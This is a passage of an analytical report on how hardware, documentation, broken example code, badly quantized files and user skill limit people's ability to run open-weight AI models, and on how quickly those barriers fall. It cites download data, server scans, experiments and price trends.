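A model with 406 million parameters needs about 0.8 GB at 16 bits per weight, so it fits on a cheap laptop. DeepSeek v3 needs a server with eight expensive GPUs. Longpre and colleagues conclude that some "power users" have moved up to very large models while the computing available to most of the community has grown modestly. If that is right, the move to larger models between 2023 and 2025 came from a small group with money or access to an employer's or university's machines, rather than from hardware becoming easier for everyone to get.

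The mean is good evidence that such a group exists, but the median is weaker evidence that everyone else was unable to run larger models, because many people download small models by choice. In 2025, about a third of downloads were of models that only convert text into numbers, typically so that a program can search or sort documents. These models are small because the job doesn't require a large one, so a person who needs one would gain little from having more GPUs. To tell whether users chose small models or couldn't run larger ones, researchers would have to know what the users wanted to do.

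The model sizes are also somewhat uncertain. Hugging Face had a recorded parameter count for only 23.6% of the models, and the researchers estimated most of the others from file size. A quantized file is small for its number of parameters, so this method may underestimate the parameter counts of some large quantized models.

Longpre and colleagues suggest that the lag between developers making large models and others using them "may span over a year". They infer this from a second comparison, in which newly created models were larger on average than downloaded ones and their mean size was rising faster. The estimate is rough, because many uploaded models are never used and the comparison doesn't follow individual models from release to first use. DeepSeek R1 came out in January 2025 and was the most downloaded of the year's new models by August, so people who had the hardware to run it evidently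 didn't wait a year. People without that hardware may have to wait much longer.

### Documentation and popularity

A user who has the hardware still has to work out how to load the model. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied whether the way developers present their models is related to the models' popularity. They recorded 31 features of 66,909 models on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026, including the length of the model card, the number of code examples and the file format. They then compared the most popular 10% with the least popular 80%, leaving out the models in between to sharpen the contrast. They ran this comparison once using downloads in the previous 30 days and once using likes from registered users.

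The most downloaded models had longer cards, with a median of 451 words, compared with 234 for the least downloaded. Their cards also had more code that users could copy and more links to the research paper or the project's GitHub code.

| Feature | Measure | Effect on downloads comparison | Effect on likes comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the model card | Cliff's δ | 0.296 | 0.292 |
| Blocks of example code | Cliff's δ | 0.282 | 0.252 |
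| References to research papers | Cliff's δ | 0.268 | 0.249 |
| Links to GitHub | Cliff's δ | 0.264 | 0.227 |
| Ready-made citation | Cramér's V | 0.183 | 0.152 |
| Label naming the model's task | Cramér's V | 0.128 | 0.098 |
| Configuration file | Cramér's V | 0.116 | 0.065 |
| Weights in the safetensors format | Cramér's V | 0.107 | 0.069 |

Cliff's δ compares randomly chosen pairs of one popular and one unpopular model. It is the share of pairs in which the popular model has more of a feature, minus the share in which it has less. A value of 0.296 for card length means that the popular model has the longer card in about 65% of pairs, if ties are ignored. Cramér's V measures how strongly two yes-or-no properties go together, from 0 for no connection to 1 for a perfect one.

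Every effect in the table is small or negligible by the usual conventions. With so many models, even tiny differences are statistically significant, and the differences in downloads were significant for 28 of the 31 features. Only 13 of them reached the threshold for a small effect, and none reached the threshold for a medium one.

The last three rows concern packaging. Standard software uses the task label and the configuration file to load a model automatically, and safetensors is a file format that, unlike an older format, can't hide harmful code. These features are associated slightly more with downloads than with likes, which makes sense if they mainly help programs fetch and run a model.

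Small differences between popular and unpopular models can still predict popularity when combined. Wu and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into groups, on all the useful features together. When they measured popularity by downloads, it ranked the popular model above the unpopular one in 86% of pairs. The most useful feature was the length of the model card, followed by the size of the model's files, but scrambling card length lowered the 86% figure by only about 3.5 percentage points.

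Quantized models made up 31.1% of the least liked models and 14.7% of the most liked, but their share was almost the same among the least and most downloaded. Wu and colleagues suggest that people download a quantized version because they can deploy it, but don't treat it as a separate model worth a like. If so, likes are a poor guide to which version people run.

These results don't show that writing a longer card brings in users. A famous company already has both an audience and staff to write documentation, and Wu and colleagues measured reputation only by the type of organization behind a model. They also recorded the cards and the popularity on the same day, so some developers may have improved a card after their model became popular. When they trained the classifier on one type of contributor, such as companies, and tested it on another, such as universities, its accuracy fell considerably.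 Researchers who added model cards to existing models in an experiment could better test for cause.

The selection of models may also hide part of the effect. The team started with nearly 2.7 million models and kept 2.5%. One filter, which required at least two likes, reduced 967,002 models to 66,909. If a model's card is so poor that nobody can get the model running, the model will probably have no likes and be missing from the study. Bad documentation could therefore matter more among the discarded models than among those kept.

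### Counting self-hosted servers

A person who downloads a model may never run it. Servers are more direct evidence of use, because a scanner can find some of them while they are running.

For *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) searched FOFA, an index of internet-connected devices, for 15 programs that people use to run or build AI models. They found 320,102 public services as of 20 April 2025. Of these, 155,423 ran Ollama and only 6,077 ran vLLM, an engine more typical of large models on expensive hardware.

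The total overstates the number of people running models. It includes 24,531 Jupyter notebooks, which programmers use for all sorts of work, and 4,526 pages made with FastAPI, another general tool. It also includes 37,242 copies of Open WebUI, a chat window that often sits on top of Ollama, so one installation may appear twice. Open WebUI can also connect to a hosted service, in which case the server may not be running a model.

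Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) made a much more careful count for Ollama in *Ollama in the Wild*. They scanned all of IPv4, the older internet address system, nearly every day from February 2025 to February 2026, and counted an address only if it gave a proper Ollama response. They found about 13,000 such addresses on an average day, with a peak of 16,821 on 25 April 2025. Hou and colleagues' count, from five days earlier, was about nine times as large as that peak. Much of the gap is probably because a search index can keep listing a server after it has disappeared.

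Over the whole year, Xu and colleagues saw 152,137 different addresses. This total is close to Hou and colleagues' 155,423 only by coincidence, because the latter was meant to describe a single date. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) cites the yearly total directly after Hou and colleagues' figure, which could make the two seem to confirm each other. The yearly total is also not a count of servers, because a rented machine can come back under a new address and be counted again. About a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day, and half appeared on five days or fewer, though some of these were short experiments.

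Most people who run Ollama won't appear in either study. Xu and colleagues explain that an ordinary installation accepts connections only from the same computer, although Hou and colleagues describe it as open to the internet by default. The scans can detect an installation when its owner uses the standard Docker setup or follows a tutorial on reaching it from other machines, and no firewall blocks the connection. They therefore miss the typical home user and pick up people who rented a server and left it open. Among the addresses whose names gave a clue to their owner, 57% belonged to cloud and hosting companies and about 15% to home internet connections.

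The models on these servers were mostly small. The most common was a 271 MB version of SmolLM2 with 135 million parameters. By January 2026 it was on about 6,400 servers a day, roughly 40% of those online. Anyone who finds an open Ollama server can make it download a model, so strangers may have installed some of these copies. Other common models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. This fits the low median in the download records, although people with large and valuable servers probably protect them more carefully.

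Open servers also let some people avoid the usual barriers. Hou and colleagues mention public websites that list these servers. A stranger can pick one and use its models without buying hardware, installing anything or paying, and usually without a company checking the requests. For now, most of the models available this way are small enough to run on the stranger's own laptop.

### People who leave no trace

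None of these records include hosted use. A person who uses DeepSeek R1 through a company's website adds nothing to its download count. The company may download the weights once and then serve them to a million customers, so the few percent of downloads that went to DeepSeek's largest models could represent far more users than the downloads of all the small models combined. Longpre and colleagues considered using data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts, but decided against it because it covers a limited range of models and its customers are not typical.

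One person can also produce many downloads. A programmer who tries ten models in a month adds ten downloads to the count. Even after Longpre and colleagues' corrections, a script that fetches the same model every morning adds one a day.

People who gave up because a model was too hard to use are the hardest to count. Someone who reads the installation instructions and closes the page leaves no download, forum post or server. Download records also can't separate people who gave up after downloading the files from those who got the model running. The forum studies include some frustrated people, but only those who cared enough to write about it.

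Roberts could estimate how many people the Chinese firewall kept out because her survey data included people who had never tried to get around it. In a similar survey about AI, researchers would ask a sample of the general public whether they had heard of models they could run themselves, whether they had tried to run one, and at what point they stopped. Without such a survey, researchers can describe in some detail the people who got a model running, but they can't say what fraction of those who wanted to run one succeeded.

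## Experiments and tests: documentation, packaging and user skill

Popular models tend to have longer model cards, but this doesn't show that the cards attract users. Liang, Rajani and colleagues tested for this effect by adding cards to existing models on Hugging Face in November 2022 (*What's documented in AI?*, 2024).

### Adding model cards to 42 models

Liang and colleagues counted 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022, of which only 32,111 had a model card. Only about a quarter of the sections that developers wrote on a model's uses gave practical help, such as installation steps or example code.

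The team chose 42 models from the 5,000 most downloaded. All dated from 2021 or 2022 and had either no model card or one of 100 words or fewer. One author, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote a detailed card for each. This took about 40 minutes per model, and the new cards averaged almost 600 words.

Downloads rise and fall for many reasons, so the team also drew 92 comparison models at random from those that met the same conditions, and added no cards to them. For both groups, they compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before the new cards appeared with the three weeks after. They divided each model's downloads by its own earlier average, so that the most popular models wouldn't dominate the result. The estimate is a subtraction:

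effect of a card = change for models with a new card − change for comparison models

They uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| Batch | New cards | Change in downloads with a new card | Change for comparison models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week of 7 November | 26 | +2.2% (−1.5% to +5.9%) | +2.4% (+0.5% to +4.4%) |
| Week of 14 November | 16 | +29.0% (+10.6% to +47.5%) | No significant change |

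The later batch shows a large rise, but the earlier one shows no effect. The average over all 42 models is about 12%, which describes neither batch because the two results are so far apart.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday, when people download fewer models, may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch. This explanation is weak because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within the three weeks after both uploads, and the comparison models went through the same holiday. The difference may be due to chance. There were only 16 models, so much of the rise could have come from a few whose downloads jumped for an unrelated reason, such as a popular program starting to fetch them.

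The design supports a causal claim if downloads in the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. That is plausible because the comparison models were very similar, so the experiment is better evidence than a correlation. But Liang and colleagues don't say that they chose at random which models got a card, and they call for larger randomized studies. They also measured downloads, not successful use. All 42 models were already popular, so many people had managed to use them without a card.

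This is an early result, and later studies of model cards describe the cards but don't repeat the experiment. Wu and colleagues read the cards of 18 popular models and found example code on 17 of them. Some widely used models still lack it, such as a Microsoft language model cited in *Generate with CodeXHug* (2026). Cards can also be unreliable. In *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues tested 500 models that judge whether a text is positive or negative. About 80% lacked detailed information about the model, its training and its evaluation, and about 88% of the developers overstated their model's performance on the card.

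### Example code that doesn't run

Example code is probably the most useful part of a model card for a newcomer, who can copy a few lines and have a working model. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Executability of Example Code in Hugging Face Model Cards*, tried to run the examples from 291 cards. They report that 65.98% failed, or 192 of the 291.

The model card often didn't state which other software the code needed, or which versions. Some code relied on features of the developer's own computer that the card never mentioned. Other code had stopped working because the libraries it used had changed since the developer wrote it.

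This last kind of failure can persist for a long time. As Hugging Face's *From doctest to runnable Markdown* explains, many projects no longer run the examples in their documentation automatically, so nobody notices a broken one until a user copies it and gets an error. Hugging Face now has a tool that lets projects run these examples as tests.

Larger models had higher failure rates, perhaps partly because of their memory and software requirements. Examples for speech, images and mixed media were especially likely to fail.

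Yao and colleagues measured how often code fails when run as printed, not how often people give up. An experienced programmer who sees that a library has renamed a function can correct the line in a minute, while a beginner may not understand the error message. One person's fix can help other users, since the developer can correct the model card and any user can post the correction on the model's discussion board.

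Because some code examples are broken, studies that count examples may understate how much good documentation matters. They count a model card with broken code the same as one with working code.

### Files that load but give useless answers

A badly quantized model may fail without producing an error message, unlike broken example code. In August 2026, Patodiya tested files from the official Ollama library, where Ollama users commonly get their models. The test covered 15 model lines and included every file of up to 8 GB that could write code and follow instructions and had a stated quantization level. Of these 305 files, all but 14 were quantized.

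Patodiya first tested each file on 15 short Python problems, chosen because every working version of one model family could solve them. If a file solved two or fewer, and less compressed versions of the same model typically solved at least eight, Patodiya tested the file on the full set of 164 problems. Seven files, or 2.3%, did not work. Six solved no problems and the other solved six.

All seven were small models quantized to nominally 2 or 3 bits per weight. Four were versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, two of Llama 3.2 1B and one of Phi-3.5-mini. The library had 48 files of models with at most four billion parameters quantized this heavily, so about one in seven of those failed. The real number of bad files is probably higher, because the test only detects a file that does much worse than less compressed versions of the same model. All 12 versions of DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B did poorly, including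 the unquantized one, so none of them counted as failures.

The seven files loaded and produced text at the usual speed, with no error. Patodiya prompted them to write a function that returns the length of a piece of text. One 3-bit Qwen file produced a fluent introduction, the function's opening line and a description of what the function would do, but no code to do it. The 2-bit version was more obviously broken, stringing unrelated words together until it reached the length limit. Even then, a user can't tell whether the model, the file or the settings are at fault. Many would probably blame the model and try another.

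To find the cause, Patodiya downloaded the original Qwen and Phi weights and quantized them again by the method the library appeared to have used. After Patodiya set part of the Phi model to an older format, the results exactly matched the weights in all five library files. The files were therefore faithful conversions of the original models. The first version of the study had called them defective because it compared them with files that another distributor had prepared differently.

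The library's files were made without calibration, a step in which the software runs the original model on sample text and records how strongly different parts of it respond. The software then uses this record to choose a rounding that does less damage where accuracy matters most. Patodiya quantized the models again with calibration and compared the scores.

| Model and quantization level | Library file | Calibrated files | Library's 4-bit file |
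|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, 2-bit | 0 | 106–113 | 132 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, 3-bit small | 0 | 13–30 | 132 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, 3-bit medium | 0 | 76–89 | 132 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, 3-bit large | 0 | 80–86 | 132 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, 2-bit | 0 | 37 | 74 |

Scores are the number of problems solved out of 164. Calibration at least partly restored four of the five files. Patodiya kept the Qwen models' weights, software and storage format the same, so the comparison supports the claim that calibration caused the difference in their scores. The Phi result is less clear, because a newer storage format had already raised the score from 0 to 21 before calibration raised it to 37. Patodiya did not rebuild the two Llama files, whose original weights are available only under a restricted licence.

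A user can't predict the problem from the label, because the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B went through the same process without calibration and still worked. Researchers can misdiagnose it too. The SynConfRoute paper, which describes a system that chooses between small coding models, reports a score of zero for the 2-bit Qwen model run through Ollama and attributes it to the low precision. But Patodiya's calibrated 2-bit versions solved about two-thirds of the problems, although the SynConfRoute test may have used a different file.

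Missing settings can have a similar effect. Two versions of DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B that a volunteer had uploaded to Hugging Face lacked the template an inference engine uses to format conversations. The engine used a generic format instead, and the two versions solved 16 and 18 of the 164 problems. With the right template, they solved 98 and 101.

People who know about these problems can avoid them easily. A working 4-bit version of the Qwen model takes up 1.8 GB, compared with 1.7 GB for the largest of the broken 3-bit files. The library's operators could also test each file in about half a minute, yet in October 2026 they were still offering the five rebuilt files unchanged, with no warning. A silent failure can prolong a shared barrier because people have less reason to look for the cause. In this case, though, after Patodiya reported the Qwen failures publicly, the GitHub user mitoyosh reproduced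 one on another machine and suggested that calibration might be the cause.

### Skill in using a working model

A person with a working model still has to ask it useful questions and judge the answers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people do this in a field they don't know. The participants used hosted models from 2025, so they didn't have to install anything or buy hardware.

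The study had 57 participants, all with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy. They answered many written questions over two months, alternating between having access to AI models and having only the ordinary internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program in Python. Each typically did one long computer-based task, and the researchers randomly decided whether that person could use AI models.

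Participants did better with models on seven of the eight tests. Zhang and colleagues write that participants were 4.16 times as accurate with models (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of success rates. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or about three and a half times.

The exception was a test on which participants scored 0.53 with models and 0.58 without, a difference that could easily be chance. All of them had received the key research paper in advance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models added little because people no longer had to find the right source. If so, a good document can replace some of the help that a model gives. However, the researchers also accidentally left out part of the test's instructions, so the result is weak evidence.

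Novices using models often scored lower than the same kinds of models working alone. On one test, the models scored 0.61 alone and the novices using them scored 0.42. On another, the scores were 0.49 and 0.25. The novices scored higher on some tests, including one where they scored 0.28 and the best model scored 0.21.

This may be partly because novices didn't know when to trust a model. About 83% of those who used models tried to check the answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when models disagreed. (These percentages fit a total of 77, so the researchers probably counted some people more than once.) Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. But a novice who sees conflicting answers can't know which model will score best, so the best model is a high standard for comparison.

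The random assignment of the 47 technical participants supports the claim that access to models changed their scores. The alternating design for the other ten supports this claim less strongly, because a fixed order can favor one condition. Participants knew which condition they were in, and the researchers couldn't rule out that some used models when they weren't supposed to. The comparison with models alone is weaker still, because the researchers tested the models separately and under different conditions, so it shows a gap but doesn't establish its cause.

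Lack of skill is a barrier that each user faces separately. In this study, it reduced what people got from a model but didn't keep them from using it. The results may overstate how well novices in general would do, because some participants, though beginners in biology, had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts for them. Current models are also much stronger than those in the study. Whether that narrows the gap depends on whether people learn to recognize when a model is right, which a better model doesn't guarantee. The tests took place entirely on computers, so they didn't measure skill in a laboratory.

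### A free tool that many students ignored

None of these experiments tests whether people who don't use a technology would start if someone removed the difficulty. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2019) tested this for the Chinese firewall. The trial concerns blocked websites, but it provides unusually direct evidence on whether the barrier or a lack of interest causes low use.

In 2015, Chen and Yang recruited 1,807 students at two universities in Beijing, 331 of whom already used a tool to get around the firewall. They gave about two-thirds of the other 1,476, chosen at random, a free 18-month subscription to such a tool, which normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up. They also chose students at random to encourage to read foreign news. For the first two months, they sent these students newsletters about blocked news sites. For the next two, they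 gave them quizzes whose answers were on the front page of the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*, and paid $2.50 for each correct round.

According to Chen and Yang's 2018 draft, only 53% of the students who received the tool without encouragement activated it, despite six rounds of reminders. Students ignoring the researchers' messages doesn't fully explain this, because 86% of the 100 students who were told in the same way that they had won a free subscription to a Chinese video service activated it within a week.

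Even students who used the free tool regularly seldom read foreign news, the use that most concerned the censors. Fewer than 5% of those without encouragement visited foreign news sites more than twice a week. They still spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, including Google, YouTube and Facebook.

Encouragement raised the activation rate by 15 percentage points. During the quizzes, the students who had activated the tool spent an average of 5.6 minutes a week on the *New York Times* site. The habit continued after the payments stopped, and when the free subscription ended, about 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew it.

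Students in the trial hardly read more while they received only newsletters, but their reading rose when the quizzes gave them a reason to visit. This suggests that it may not be enough to "tell people where to look," the lesson Yang drew in an article by the American Economic Association. The newsletters always came first, though, so we can't tell from the trial whether the quizzes would have worked as well without them.

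This is the strongest design for a causal claim about use. The researchers randomly assigned the tool and the encouragement, and they had logs of what students did with it. The logs didn't cover students without the tool, so comparisons with that group rely on surveys. About a quarter of the students had dropped out by the final survey, but the rate didn't differ between the groups.

The result doesn't carry over directly to AI models. The participants were mostly students at an elite university, and the researchers were interested in whether they read political news. Someone who wants a model for a particular job may need no encouragement. But the trial supports Roberts's survey evidence that many people ignore an available tool, and it suggests that many who do adopt one will use it for something ordinary.

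The experiment left 331 students (18% of the recruits) out when it assigned free subscriptions, because they had wanted access enough to find their own tool for getting around the firewall. Its finding of low demand therefore applies only to the students whom the firewall had kept out.

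## How fast the hardware barrier falls

A person who can't afford the hardware for a new model may be able to get the same capability later. That model may become cheaper to run, a smaller model may match it, or an open-weight model may match a closed one, whose developer keeps the weights private. These trends move at different speeds and help different users, though people often confuse them.

Anyone who needs DeepSeek's R1 itself still has to buy or rent eight data-center GPUs, but most people only need a model that performs as well. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single score. The May 2025 version of R1 scored 142.2. In February 2026, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba scored 144.9 with 35 billion parameters, about a nineteenth as many as R1. At 4 bits per weight, a model of that size fits on one gaming GPU.

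If only a closed model can do what someone wants, they can't run it themselves on any hardware and have to wait for an open-weight model that matches it.

### What fits on a gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that could run on one gaming GPU matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. The GPU was NVIDIA's RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of memory and cost under $2,500.

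To find the largest model the card could hold, Epoch AI set aside about 7 GB of its memory for the key-value cache and 2 GB for other software. The rest could hold about 40 billion parameters at roughly 4 bits each. Epoch AI then collected the best scores of open-weight models below that limit, or below 28 billion parameters for the previous card, the RTX 4090. It fitted one straight line to these scores by release date and another to the scores of the best models overall. The lag is the average number of months between the two lines.

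| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | PhD-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of several tests | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | Votes by people who compare two models' answers | 12.4 months |

The Artificial Analysis index includes GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, so its agreement with them adds little evidence. LM Arena gives a much longer lag. One possible reason is that developers can tune a small model to a well-known test, for example by training it on similar questions. The model can then match an older large model's score before it is as good at other work, which makes the lag measured on that test too short. Epoch AI warns that small open models are more likely to have had this kind of tuning.

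*How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, supports this explanation. Open models of all sizes were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The private tests may also cover harder skills, so tuning may not explain the whole difference. LM Arena rankings can also mislead, because voters may prefer a pleasant style to a correct answer.

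Epoch AI's memory calculation assumes a text of only 8,000 tokens. Some reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, average 20,000 tokens of output. Epoch AI estimates that the cache for that output would take 15 GiB, leaving room for about 25 billion parameters instead of 40 billion. Several of the strongest small models in the comparison had between 30 and 33 billion parameters, so they would no longer fit unless the cache were shrunk. The scores also came from leaderboards and developers, and may reflect models run at higher precision than the 4 bits that fit on the card. A patient user can, however, run a larger model by keeping part of it in the computer's ordinary memory, though it will run much more slowly.

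Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of dated findings, has no newer estimate for consumer hardware, but Alibaba's 35-billion-parameter model allows a rough check. According to Epoch AI's record of the leading scores, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 144.6 at the end of March 2025, eleven months before Alibaba's model reached nearly the same score. That lag is within the 2025 range, but given the margin of error on Alibaba's score (141.0 to 151.4), it could be anywhere from about 3 to 14 months. The score is also for the version that Alibaba hosts, and a 4-bit copy run at home might do worse.

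Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concluded that open models for personal computers are "accessible for billions of people" and that any new capability will probably be widely available within a year. Billions is too high, because the estimate assumes a $2,500 graphics card that few computer owners have. The one-year forecast is reasonable for general ability, but a particular dangerous skill could take more or less time, since the lag already differs between tests.

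### The price of a given result

The price of getting a result from a hosted service has fallen faster than the price of hardware. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the lowest token prices on offer between April 2024 and October 2025. They multiplied these by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark, which gave the cost of the whole test, and fitted this equation:

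log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit, ln(score / (1 − score)), accounts for gains becoming harder as a score approaches 100%. The coefficient β₂ measures how the price of a fixed score changes over time. With natural logarithms and time in years, a value of −1.6 means the price falls fivefold each year, and −2.3 means it falls tenfold.

Researchers found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold each year among models that offered the best score for their price. The fall was roughly half as large when they included all models. On GPQA-Diamond, it was 31-fold for the highest-scoring group and 1.7-fold for the lowest. For software engineering, they had 21 data points, too few to rule out that prices hadn't fallen at all.

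Epoch AI earlier estimated that prices fall 9- to 900-fold a year, but it used the price per token. Newer models often use many more tokens to reach an answer, so the price of a finished job falls more slowly than the price of a token.

The latest estimate is higher than Gundlach and colleagues'. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports an average fall of 47% per quarter, or about 13-fold a year, on five tests of mathematics, science and games.

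In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the update. The table shows what a job that uses $1,000 of inference today, about the cost of one of these attacks, would cost later if each rate continued.

| Yearly fall in price | After one year | After two years |
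|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | $77 | $6 |
| 10-fold | $100 | $10 |
| 5-fold | $200 | $40 |
| 1.5-fold (computing alone) | $667 | $444 |

The 13-fold average covers a wide range of rates. When models first reach a given level of performance, its price falls 75-fold a year, but two years later it falls only 4.7-fold a year. At those rates, a $1,000 job at a newly reached level would cost about $13 after a year, while a $1,000 job that models could already do two years earlier would still cost about $213. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up.

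The last row comes from their comparison with other technologies, in which AI became cheaper "six times faster than compute". The comparison works if it is between exponential rates, in which case the price of computing fell by a factor of about 1.5 a year. This is similar to Pilz and colleagues' figure for AI chips, a doubling of performance per dollar every two years. Simply dividing AI's factor of 13 by 6 can't be right, because they also say that AI became cheaper 18 times faster than batteries, and 13 divided by 18 would mean that batteries became more expensive.

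### Why owning the hardware doesn't get cheaper as quickly

For a person who wants to own a machine for one particular model, 1.5-fold a year is the better guide. At that rate, the price of the GPUs for DeepSeek v3 would take more than 11 years to fall from $256,000 to $2,500, compared with less than two years at 13-fold a year. The slower rate is still only a rough guide, because the owner mainly needs memory, and its price can move differently from that of computation.

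Hosted prices fall faster partly because customers can change models. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA-Diamond with an OpenAI reasoning model cost about 30 cents per question. (Roodman and Bye call the model o3, but Epoch AI's tables give that release date for o3-mini.) Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for four hundredths of a cent per question. Customers could get the lower price just by switching models, but someone who had bought hardware for a particular open-weight model would have had to find a cheaper model that could do the same work.

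Better inference engines also help hosts more than home users. If an engine lets a shared server handle twice as many simultaneous requests, the host can halve its price, but someone running one request at a time at home gains little.

In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr argued that part of the fall in prices may come from subsidy rather than better technology, because investors' money lets AI companies sell at a loss. To reduce this problem, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models. Any company can host these, so competition should keep their price close to the cost of the GPUs. After also allowing for cheaper hardware, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better algorithms contributed about a threefold improvement a year. Much of that improvement is useful to home users, provided it comes from smaller or more efficient models that they can download.

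The people with the most reason to avoid a host therefore benefit least from the fastest price falls.

### The distance between open and closed models

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model. Raschka (2026) measured this gap in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* using an index of benchmark scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

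These figures depend on the date they are measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows each day until a better open-weight model appears. Among earlier releases, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at launch, Kimi K3 was 95 and DeepSeek R1 was 130. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

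Open-weight models show little sign of closing the gap. Epoch AI estimated their average lag on its index at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a lag of about 4.4 months, measured instead by the length of the tasks that models can complete.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity, which matters more for misuse than most general tests do. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, 6 to 7 months behind closed models. Software makers have that time to find and fix flaws with the closed models before an equally capable model is available without a host's controls. The Firefox attacks show that GLM-5.3 is already good enough to be dangerous, so the delay postpones this sort of risk but doesn't prevent it.

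The leading open-weight models need expensive servers, so these gaps indicate when a well-funded group can run a capability privately. An individual with a gaming card must use smaller models and so waits longer. On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models of early 2026 were four months behind, and Alibaba's 35-billion-parameter model was about eleven months behind. This suggests that the hardware barrier adds about seven months for the individual. That estimate is based on a single small model and has a wide margin of error, but it probably measures the effect of expensive hardware better than the full 6 to 12 months does, because part of that delay affects everyone who relies on open weights.

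### Larger models and longer jobs

Several developments raise the hardware barrier. The largest open-weight models grew about sevenfold in the two years between Llama 3.1 405B and Kimi K3, and so did the memory they need at 4 bits per weight. If computing prices fell 1.5-fold a year, they fell by only a little more than half over those two years. Someone who always wants the best open-weight model therefore has to spend more than before, though someone who wants a fixed level of ability can spend much less. Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, is also far too large for a gaming card.

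Memory in consumer machines has grown much more slowly. NVIDIA's top gaming card went from 24 GB to 32 GB in one generation. *The Hardware Stood Still*, a newsletter article about running AI at home, puts the memory limit for a single consumer machine at 128 GB and predicts that it will last through at least the end of 2026. Some hobbyists are trying to link several machines, but Kimi K3's published files would fill at least 13 machines of that size, not counting the cache. The 128 GB limit is one writer's judgment, but even a machine with twice the memory would hold only a sixth of the model.

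Models also do more computation per job. Epoch AI found that the average length of a reasoning model's output was growing fivefold a year, compared with 2.2-fold for other models. If the price per token also falls fivefold a year, the customer pays the same for each reasoning model answer. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a fixed benchmark score fell steeply, but the cost of running a benchmark on then-current models stayed flat or rose. Some runs of a software engineering test cost thousands of dollars.

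Coding agents need still more tokens, because they read files, write code, run it and try again over many steps. For a home user, this mostly means longer waits. A machine that produces 20 tokens a second, for example, takes about 14 hours to produce a million. A chat user would hardly notice that speed, but someone running an agent might wait all night for one attempt.

Hardware can also become more expensive. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, and each chip cost tens of thousands of dollars. Shortages can keep prices high even when new chips do more per dollar. These shortages may also affect gaming cards, which need some of the same factory capacity and memory, so the August 2025 price of $2,500 is an unreliable guide to current prices. Epoch AI estimates that the total capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold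 in a year, but individuals will probably get most of the benefit through hosted services.

### What a 32 GB laptop can do

A modest machine is already enough for some professional work. In *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, Hilbig (2026) used Ollama to run five open-weight models, with 14 to 31 billion parameters, on an Apple laptop with 32 GB of memory. Hilbig compared them with four hosted models on 34 political science tasks, such as deciding whether a text supports a policy or what kind of event it describes. Most tasks had 500 texts.

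The main measure was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the texts that belong in a category and wrongly includes fewer that don't. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a hosted model, had the highest average, 0.668. The best model on the laptop, Google's Gemma 4 31B, averaged 0.648. When Hilbig picked the best laptop model and the best hosted model separately for each task, the laptop model matched or beat the hosted one on 9 of the 34 tasks and scored 0.015 lower on average.

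| Type of task | Best hosted model, average F1 | Best laptop model, average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple: few categories and short instructions | 0.740 | 0.735 |
| Complex: many categories or several answers per text | 0.605 | 0.555 |

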